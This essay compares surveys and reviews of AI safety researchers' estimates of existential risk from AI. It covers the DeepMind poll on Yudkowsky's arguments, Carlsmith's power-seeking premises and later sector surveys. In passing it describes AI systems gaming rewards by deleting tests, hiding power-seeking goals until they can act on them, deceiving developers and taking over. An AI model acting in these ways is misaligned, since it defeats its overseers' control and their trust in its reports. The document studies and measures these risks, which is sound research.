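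Self-selection could have a larger effect. Max Daniel, another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's report, noted that people are more likely to work on AI safety if they think a catastrophe is likely. If people's estimates differ only through random error, those who join the field will be those who erred on the high side, so their average will be too high. But if some people are better at spotting danger early, those who join first may be the most accurate. Selection into the field affects both surveys, so it does not explain the gap between them. But people also choose between employers within the field, and the same process could leave one office more worried than another without showing which was right.

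Bensinger's position at MIRI may have influenced his colleagues' answers more than those of strangers at other organisations. But even if it added 20 points to every MIRI answer, the MIRI mean on Q2 would have been 60 per cent without it, more than twice the mean for everyone else who named an employer.

Reporting pressure is the most serious problem for comparing OpenAI with the other employers, because it may differ between workplaces. Ryan Carey, who also commented on Carlsmith's report, thought that people with a name or brand to protect gain credibility from low estimates. A lab has a brand to protect, and its staff may worry that a high estimate would make the company look bad. MIRI's leaders were openly pessimistic, so a high estimate would have embarrassed nobody there. If OpenAI's six respondents reported about two thirds of the probability they believed, and people at FHI, CHAI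 and Open Philanthropy were fully candid, the ten-point gap on Q2 would disappear. The OpenAI respondents' beliefs would match MIRI's mean only if they had reported about a quarter of the probability they believed.

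## What DeepMind's alignment team said about itself

No respondent to the 2021 probability survey named DeepMind as their employer. The nearest substitute is from August 2022, when eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. They gave no probabilities, but their ratings show which of the arguments they accepted.

The arguments come from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published in June 2022. Yudkowsky called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and said he had failed to find a better way to present the material. The first nine arguments are about strategy, including whether the world could decide not to build AGI. The next 27 are about technical obstacles to making AGI safe, and the last seven are about how badly humanity and the safety field have responded.

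### How the poll worked

Victoria Krakovna ran the poll and published it as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. She worked on the team and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The eight respondents rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Some rated Yudkowsky's own text and others rated a short summary, though all had read the original at some point.

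The published tables omit names and sort the eight ratings for each argument from most to least agreement, so readers cannot match one person's ratings across arguments. Suppose the team had split four to four on whether cooperation could prevent AGI, and again on whether weaker AI systems could remove the danger. The tables would look the same whether the same four people were pessimistic on both questions or each person was pessimistic on exactly one. A researcher's overall estimate depends on how their answers combine, so the poll cannot show how many of the eight were pessimists.

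Krakovna, replying to an August 2022 overview of the field, said DeepMind's two alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff. The eight were therefore at most two fifths of the group, and they may have been the people most interested in Yudkowsky's list. They stressed that they did not speak for DeepMind or its wider community of safety researchers.

### Agreement about machines, disagreement about people

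Krakovna's summary lists the arguments the team agreed with most, disagreed with most, and was most divided on. The table shows how many of them concern each subject.

| Subject | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most divided | Not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Technical obstacles | 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 27 |
| Humanity's response | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
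| All | 9 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 43 |

The nine arguments by Yudkowsky that the team agreed with most include none of his seven about humanity's response. They include three strategic arguments, all about what AI systems would be able to do. The four strategic arguments that divided the team are about ways to avert the danger.

Respondents widely accepted the argument that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Yudkowsky claims that a system with sufficiently high intelligence and a moderately good way to influence the world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power and becoming independent of human infrastructure. One person who agreed remarked that this claim depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Another thought that even a system limited to writing text could probably take over if many people tended to follow its advice and its developers were careless,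 but doubted that it would happen the way Yudkowsky imagined.

The team also largely agreed that training does not ensure the intended inner goals. Developers reward a system for what it does, and even if they measure success perfectly, it may still pursue a different goal. The only published comment came from someone who rated this argument "unclear". They strongly agreed that a system does not acquire the right goals automatically, but thought training usually moves its goals at least partway towards the intended ones.

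The eight respondents mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim that somebody must perform a "pivotal act", one large task that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. They agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a small group must end it with a single unilateral move. Victoria Krakovna said in a January 2023 interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, that MIRI generally thought a pivotal act would require deploying one's own AGI, which she considered very risky. One respondent thought the situation was closer to the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture, with a tiny group wanting to build an extremely ambitious AGI while most of the world would support building many limited systems instead.

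The team also disagreed with Yudkowsky's argument that there is no plan, and that a world that is going to survive would probably have one by now. They doubted that survival required the kind of plan he seemed to mean. One respondent said that, depending on what "plan" meant, either one existed or many surviving worlds would not have one.

The team was divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. Three of the four people whose comments appear rated Yudkowsky's pessimism "unclear", and the fourth mostly disagreed with it. One of the three thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult but that Western labs could feasibly cooperate, which might be enough to end the danger or at least buy time. The fourth admitted to disagreeing more on principle than because they could see a stable solution. None of the four defended Yudkowsky's view, but some of their colleagues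 presumably agreed with it, since the argument is listed among those that divided the team.

Views on cooperation affected other ratings. One respondent agreed that weaker AI systems would not be enough, but only if cooperation fails. In another comment, a respondent accepted that if weaker systems are not enough, the builders of a safe AGI would have to run it at a level where it could kill everybody. Someone hopeful about cooperation could reject all three claims, while someone without that hope might accept the first and then the other two as a result. Because the ratings are sorted, we can't check whether the team divided this way.

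### True statements and disputed consequences

Respondents often accepted an argument as written but disputed how much risk followed from it. In many of these cases they answered "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". According to the write-up, collecting separate scores for the statement and its implications would have been better. In the published comments, "misleading" or "misleadingly" appears under eight of the 43 arguments, each time next to a rating of "mostly agree".

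Yudkowsky argues that discovering a moderately powerful AI's plan to kill us would not tell us how to build a more powerful AI without such a plan. All four people who commented mostly agreed, but one added that conclusive evidence of such a plan in an existing prototype would dramatically change the debate among researchers, at the labs and around the world. Another hoped that developers could use the same inspection methods during training to avoid ever producing such a system. A researcher at MIRI could have given the same rating without sharing either view.

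The number of arguments someone accepts is therefore a poor guide to their risk estimate. In her reply to the overview, Krakovna put DeepMind's alignment researchers in the category with a 10 to 50 per cent probability of doom. In 2021, every MIRI respondent gave an answer above that range to the intent question (Q2), while five of the six OpenAI respondents gave answers within it. Krakovna was describing her colleagues' views from memory, using somebody else's categories, and "doom" may not mean what Q2 asked about. The range is also too wide to show whether DeepMind's researchers were about as worried as OpenAI's or considerably more so.

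The ratings give little evidence that lab staff felt unable to say alarming things, since the eight respondents let Krakovna publish their agreement that a superintelligence could easily take over. Any pressure to sound reassuring might have had more effect on their estimates of the resulting risk, which the poll did not measure separately.

Rohin Shah, who offered to bet against Bensinger's claim in 2021, now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky's case convinces him that misaligned goals are plausible, but not that they are extremely likely.

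Shah gave a similar answer to the argument that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them. He agreed that this could easily happen, but he expected training tasks to last a month at most. He therefore thought it natural to predict that a system would cheat to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. He could not rule out that short-term cheating would develop into such goals, and he was not very reassured by the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet hard for people to oversee.

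Wiblin, the interviewer, contrasts Shah with most people in AI safety, who he says think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals without a massive effort to prevent it. But Shah's optimism rests partly on expecting people to notice problems early and work on them, so someone could agree with him about the likely outcome and with the majority about what would happen without that work.

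### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and power-seeking

In November 2022 Zachary Kenton, Shah, Krakovna and five colleagues at DeepMind published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which describes how they thought a catastrophe from misaligned AI would happen. They reviewed earlier accounts and classified each by its technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

One technical cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training. For example, a programming system that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests can learn to delete the tests. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled earlier models doing this and said that current ones do it less often. Kenton and colleagues count feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They acknowledge the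 drawback that a single bad reward among a huge number is enough to classify a failure as specification gaming, even if that reward made no difference.

The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, a delivery robot trains in a town where every customer has a red front door. The developers reward it only for correct deliveries, so the feedback is faultless, but the robot learns to take parcels to red doors. In another town it still navigates well, but leaves a parcel at a red garage. If it had crashed on the unfamiliar streets, that would have been a failure of ability, not goal misgeneralisation. Both causes can operate in the same system.

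Either can lead to misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with an unintended goal seeks power because power would help it achieve that goal. The goal need not involve power, since money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any purpose. Kenton and colleagues also describe a path without a single power-seeking system, in which the harm comes from complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. They had not analysed this path in much depth.

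The group then asked which account was most likely, assuming that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. Their answer has four main steps:

1. Developers reach AGI by scaling up existing kinds of models and refining them with human feedback, without many more fundamental innovations.
2. A mixture of specification gaming and, slightly more often, goal misgeneralisation produces a system that compares plans by their outcomes and chooses the best one for a goal nobody intended.
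3. The system seeks power, and behaves well for the time being so that people do not discover its real goal.
4. Researchers cannot understand its internal workings well enough to catch it, and important people fail to respond adequately to early warnings.

They were more tentative about some of the details, such as whether the dangerous planning would arise mainly during the human-feedback stage.

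One reader objected that this account had more steps than a catastrophe needs. The reader argued that human feedback already rewards answers that fool the people giving it, even if the system has no secret plan. Companies might let such systems run more and more of the economy because it is profitable, and people could lose control as a result. This resembles the 2020 survey's scenario of easily measured goals. One of the DeepMind authors, giving a personal view, replied that a more detailed account is worth having if it covers most of the probability and suggests a remedy. If a system knows it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. This author guessed that an existential catastrophe from misalignment was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not.

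In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 examples from AI systems and others from human institutions. She found the evidence weaker for goal misgeneralisation and quite uncertain for power-seeking, since current systems did not pursue goals consistently enough to demonstrate it. She still estimated around a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 15 years, basing this somewhat more on conceptual arguments than on examples.

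### One shared account and 75 different ones

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind negotiated a shared view and considered only catastrophes from misaligned AI. The 2020 scenario weights were 75 people's separate estimates across all causes, so their wide spread doesn't necessarily conflict with the DeepMind group's consensus.

Two researchers can agree on the most likely account and still have very different scenario weights. Suppose one gives the DeepMind account 45 per cent of the risk from misalignment and divides the rest among several less likely ones, while a colleague gives it 90 per cent. Both would name it as the most likely. If the first attributes half of all AI risk to misalignment and the second nine tenths, their weights for this account across all causes are:

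0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5 per cent

0.90 × 0.9 = 81 per cent

In the 2020 survey these two would have looked far apart.

The DeepMind account is also broader than any of the misalignment scenarios in that survey. It does not specify whether one system or many would seek power, so it could cover much of both the hostile superintelligence scenario and the influence-seeking systems scenario. Some of the disagreement in 2020 was about this difference.

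Kenton and colleagues concluded that alignment researchers may agree more about the source of the danger than their disputes suggest. Five of the accounts they reviewed, including Carlsmith's, combined both technical causes with power-seeking. Researchers still disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it. Such disagreement could help explain the gap between MIRI's answers and everyone else's in 2021.

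### After 2022

Krakovna reviewed her poll around the end of 2023 but did not repeat it. She thought the pattern of ratings probably still held for the Google DeepMind team, perhaps with slightly more disagreement with Yudkowsky. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation after a year of progress on AI governance. Language models also seemed to her less inclined than she had expected, given their ability, to choose actions purely by their consequences. In a separate review of the threat model, she still endorsed it but was unsure how likely its deception step was in systems built from language models.

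She had hoped other groups would run the same poll. A few people had asked for the template, but as far as she could tell nobody had used it, so there are no equivalent ratings from OpenAI or MIRI to compare with DeepMind's. The eight may have agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky on much the same points as safety researchers elsewhere would.

At least one of the arguments the team accepted has since become more disputed. Yudkowsky had claimed that the methods an AI learns for solving problems we want solved readily extend to problems we don't want it to solve. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published that April, rejects this, arguing that labs spend billions of dollars training particular skills, such as programming, and that models improve much faster at those than at anything else. A critic replied that specialised training cannot take a model far beyond its general level, and that models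 trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers.

Google DeepMind has also published a broader account of the dangers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk from AI that could significantly harm humanity:

- Misuse, when a user deliberately gets an AI system to do harm, for example by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
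- Misalignment, when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- Mistakes, when the system does not realise that it will cause harm. An AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which changing any one of them would not have prevented.

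The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It gives mistakes less attention because Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from them to be much less likely. They leave out structural risks because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create, so the omission is no evidence that they consider such risks small.

Google DeepMind also assumes that AI abilities will not jump suddenly without a correspondingly large increase in computing power or research effort, although progress could still become very fast. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next. In 2022, the team was divided partly over whether abilities would increase smoothly, so some of the eight may not have shared the assumption that Google DeepMind's approach now depends on.

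The paper defines misalignment more narrowly than Q2, which asked about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. If a power grid failed because of an AI's ignorance, and the damage were great enough, the failure would fit Q2's wording but count as a mistake under the 2025 definition. A Google DeepMind researcher asked today about the risk from "misalignment" might therefore give a lower figure than they would have given to Q2, even if they were just as worried.

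## Signed reviews that split the risk into steps

The eight DeepMind researchers rated arguments but did not estimate how much danger followed from them. In 2021, outside reviewers did both when Open Philanthropy asked them to read Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk and give a probability for each step of its argument. Most signed their answers. The reviewers' overall estimates range from one in five million to more than 77 per cent.

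### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power and humanity permanently loses control of them. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

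The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Developers will be able to build APS systems, and to afford them: 65 per cent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use: 40 per cent.
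4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65 per cent.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The overall risk is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving power to the wrong people. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave him totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

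In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Doubling either of the two premises he had put at 40 per cent, for example raising the fifth to 80 per cent, would be enough to bring the product to 10 per cent. He was still at Open Philanthropy, so his estimate at least doubled in about a year without a change of employer. He has since left for Anthropic.

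### Who the reviewers were

Carlsmith published ten reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* in December 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form.

The table gives all estimates in per cent. It lists employers or occupations in brackets where the published material or other records establish them. Carlsmith's own summary has no column for employers.

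| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
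| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous (software engineer, AI research team) | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel (FHI) | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous (academic computer scientist) | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
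| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The reviewers' median estimate of the overall risk is about 3 per cent. The mean is about 17 per cent because the three highest estimates make up most of the sum.

These documents don't show whether any of the twelve worked at a lab. The anonymous software engineer seems the most likely to have done so, but an "AI research team" could also be at a university or a company that does not build the most capable systems. Some reviewers without a listed employer may have worked at a lab too.

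The clearest lab estimate comes from Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who was outside the group but had given Carlsmith comments on an earlier draft. Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent. He then decided he had set the fourth premise too low and revised his estimate to about 4 per cent. The remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent came mainly from Shah's greater optimism about remedies. These two estimates, one from a lab and one from a funder, are close, but they are very weak evidence of what their colleagues think, since another DeepMind researcher might have agreed with Garfinkel or Kokotajlo.

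### Where Soares and Garfinkel part

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave six quick figures that multiply to 69 per cent. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4 per cent, about 170 times lower. Dividing Soares's figure for each premise by Garfinkel's shows where the factor of 170 comes from:

2.8 × 1.25 × 6 × 1.9 × 3.2 × 1.3 ≈ 170

Soares and Garfinkel differ most, by a factor of 6, on the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If Garfinkel accepted Soares's 90 per cent there, his total would rise from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. If Soares accepted Garfinkel's 15 per cent, his would fall from 69 to about 12 per cent. They would still be far apart, because they also disagree about whether damage would grow into a permanent loss of power (a factor of 3.2) and whether APS systems will be possible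 by 2070 (a factor of 2.8). The gap remains large even without the disagreement about timing. Assuming that such systems do become possible by 2070, Soares's figures imply a risk of 81 per cent and Garfinkel's 1.4 per cent.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also named the third premise as his main disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepted that most conceivable goals would give a capable planner a reason to seek power, but doubted that ordinary training would produce such a planner. He imagined developers who penalise a system for using fire exits and for anything close to violence, in a training environment with only one fire exit. The system might learn to avoid only that door. In a new building, it might then use other fire exits but still refuse to hurt anyone, so its goals would be wrong but not dangerous.

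Garfinkel also described a spectrum of failures, from plane crashes, which happen unless engineers take great care, to exploding trousers, which no sensible manufacturing method would produce. He thought it an open question where on this spectrum an AI that kills everyone belongs.

Carlsmith agreed that training directly against power-seeking might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. He worried that developers might reward good behaviour from a system that was behaving well only until it could get away with misbehaving.

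Soares focused more on people and deadlines. In his view, misaligned systems could be deployed even if alignment is not extraordinarily hard, as long as it takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He expected developers to use systems with visible faults because they felt cornered, for instance after a government had copied the code and begun running it in an even riskier way. Carlsmith, by contrast, expected years of useful work on weaker systems first. A reader could accept much of what Garfinkel wrote about training and still give the third premise more than 15 per cent because of Soares's points about haste.

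On the fifth premise, Soares thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a useful warning would probably never come. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. For example, he did not expect governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but thought that an AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps to threats of war against countries that kept building AI. Garfinkel found it hard to picture how humanity would lose power at all, short of everyone dying, and would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate the loss of power directly.

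Thorstad's total is about three million times lower than Soares's. Almost all of the difference comes from the same two premises, which Thorstad put at 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. He was nearly as confident as Soares that APS systems would be possible by 2070. In his review, he called for a better positive argument that AI systems would seek power. He addressed the mathematical versions of that argument, including one Soares co-wrote in 2015, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

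### Whether multiplying lowers the answer

Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was low partly because of his method. People who want to appear reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a middling probability. Six steps at 50 per cent each multiply to under 2 per cent, and three multiply to 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these two figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected this habit, which he called the multi-stage fallacy.

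Later steps should often be more probable than they look, because whatever made the early ones come true may also make the later ones come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous AI. A bad world has a 90 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar failure and, after one, a 90 per cent chance of losing control altogether. In a good world both chances are 10 per cent. Someone who considers each step separately will put both at 50 per cent and multiply them to get 25. The correct figure is higher:

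(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

A trillion-dollar failure would be strong evidence that the world was the bad one, so the second step should have a probability of 82 per cent once the first has happened.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in an appendix to his report. It cuts the argument to three premises, which still give a risk of about 5 per cent, and restates it as a case for survival, which gives a 95 per cent chance. Soares thought the shorter version helped a little but the restatement didn't help at all, because in it humanity survives if any one step fails, so middling answers push up the chance of survival. He suggested listing conditions that might all have to hold for humanity to survive, such as 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put survival at only 22.5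 per cent. Soares offered the figures as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful, but pointed out that humanity might survive even if not all three held.

Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims really do require many things to happen. Anyone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then soon be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to estimate the probability of each part. As he had noted in the report, merging the parts can hide how much must happen for the prediction to come true. If one underlying cause links several steps, he would make that cause a separate premise. He agreed that general incompetence or very rapid progress might be such a cause, and wanted to examine this further. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when advanced AI arrives.

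Figures from three reviewers allow a rough check of whether splitting the risk into steps lowers the estimate. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he would have predicted a total closer to a couple of per cent than 0.4 per cent, and that the number of steps might have biased it downwards. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent, partly because of the same worry. Soares got 69 per cent from six steps and 77 per cent from three, and considered even 77 too low.

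Multiplying lowered the answer in all three cases, and by the largest factor for Garfinkel, but it does not account for the disagreement. If Garfinkel's estimate were 2 per cent, Soares's would still be nearly forty times as high. The company Good Judgment tested directly for the bias when it put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. It asked each forecaster whether the multiplied figure differed from the one they would have given without the steps. Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

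### What an anonymous survey would have missed, and what it does better

Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2 per cent. A survey that asked only for that figure would have missed how much they disagreed. Wallace gave APS systems a 10 per cent chance of being possible by 2070 and expected them to do great damage if they were built badly. The engineer gave them a 90 per cent chance of being possible by then, but only a 10 per cent chance of doing great damage if built badly. News of faster AI progress should alarm Wallace much more than the engineer, who was relying on early warnings and corrections to prevent the worst failures.

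The written exchanges also show which replies a reviewer would have to answer. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, as companies and countries do. Carlsmith replied that humans compete with one another too, and chimpanzees are still powerless. People could therefore lose power even if no single AI system defeated the others. Because the reasoning is written out, readers can judge whether the reply works, which they couldn't do if they had only an estimate of 0.5 per cent.

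But the reviews are poor evidence of how common each view was. Open Philanthropy chose a few reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith in one direction or the other, which partly explains the wide range. Others joined after it contacted the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. It did not prioritize the opinions of machine learning researchers. Reviewers could ask to remain anonymous, but the form encouraged them to sign, and Carlsmith would see their answers by default. Reviewers who worried about how a number might look therefore had more reason to adjust it than Bensinger's respondents did.

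Treating Soares and Garfinkel as representative of MIRI and FHI would also be a mistake. Soares's estimate is close to the average of his colleagues' anonymous answers to the intent question (Q2), but Garfinkel's is far below 10 per cent, the lowest answer from anyone who named FHI. Carlsmith's question was narrower, since it covered only power-seeking AI up to 2070. But even assuming that APS systems will be possible by then, Garfinkel's estimate rises only to 1.4 per cent.

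## Larger surveys that compare labs, universities and civil society

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers and Bensinger's 44 respondents were too few to show what a whole sector thinks. Since 2023, researchers have run several more surveys, most of them larger, of people at companies, universities and civil society organisations (nonprofits and think tanks). None of them used Bensinger's questions with safety staff at named labs. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only two polls of safety and governance specialists, from 2020 and 2021, and there seems to be no newer public poll in which safety staff at named labs give a probability of catastrophe. Some of the later surveys included such staff but covered other topics, while the rest covered catastrophe but had mostly other respondents.

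### What labs should do

Jonas Schuett, who had helped run the 2020 scenario survey, later led another at the Centre for the Governance of AI. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists in April and May that year, and 51 (55 per cent) replied. The comparison by sector covers 25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. "Labs" included Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

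Of the 33 respondents who agreed to have their names published, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, including Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton. One worked at Anthropic, and none named OpenAI or MIRI. DeepMind may therefore have supplied close to half of the lab group in 2023, though nobody named it as an employer in 2021.

The survey listed 50 practices, such as assessing a model's risks before release and hiring outsiders to attack it and find its faults. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree that labs should do it) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for all 50 practices and for four on which the sectors differed.

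| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a suitable government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

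Lab staff agreed most on average. They scored 0.38 points higher than academics, equivalent to answering one step higher on 19 of the 50 practices. Schuett and colleagues found this difference highly significant, but their test overstates the certainty. It pairs every answer from one group with every answer from the other and counts how often the first is higher. Groups of 25 and 13 people form only 325 pairs, but the published count is 325,295, so the test must have treated each person's ratings of up to 50 practices as if they came from different people. A few enthusiastic lab employees could have produced much of the difference.

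Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors on individual practices, though people at labs were somewhat more supportive than others of scrutiny by fellow researchers and less supportive of telling the government before a release. They also gave less support to pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). These differences may reflect companies' interest in keeping such decisions to themselves, but with groups this small they could be due to chance.

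Agreement with a safety practice is a poor measure of how much danger someone sees. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can still think it worthwhile to assess risks before release, because models can also help fraudsters or give bad medical advice. A person who puts it at 95 per cent might rate the same practice lower because they think no assessment will save anyone. People at labs may also have been endorsing their own routines, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already paid outsiders to attack their models. There was also almost no disagreement about the most popular practices, with 98 per cent of respondents supporting risk assessments before release.

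### AI researchers in industry and academia

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks a question much closer to Bensinger's. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a 15 per cent response rate. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace (2025) said in *FAQ* that the results were coming soon.

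Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version specified the next 100 years, and another covered only people losing control of advanced systems. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

The median was 5 per cent in both industry and academia. With thousands of respondents, a large difference would probably show up, but a smaller one could be hidden if many people in both sectors answered exactly 5 per cent. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, both sectors again gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5 per cent. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving "on balance good" outcomes a median of 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among academics.

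Answers differed more by how much thought people had given the subject. The median answer to the extinction question was 9 per cent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little or very little. When discussing a similar pattern elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues warn that thinking may not be the cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

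"Industry" in this survey means any company whose staff publish AI research. It covers both someone who improves speech recognition for a phone maker and someone who tests new models for deception at OpenAI. Safety specialists can only have been a small part of this group. Only about 10 per cent of respondents across all sectors called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, and Grace treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI safety community. The industry median would hardly have moved even if staff in the labs' safety teams had given much higher or lower answers than their industry colleagues.

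### Specialism and familiarity

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that separates safety researchers from other people in AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies, about 10 per cent. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was also attending, so they are not a sample of lab staff.

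Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did not give a probability for any of the nine. These are the averages for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
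| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On these statements, academics and industry staff differed by at most 0.3 points. Safety researchers differed from both groups by at least 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, and by at least 1.4 on whether people can always turn an AI off. People's specialism therefore predicted their answers much better than whether they worked for a university or a company.

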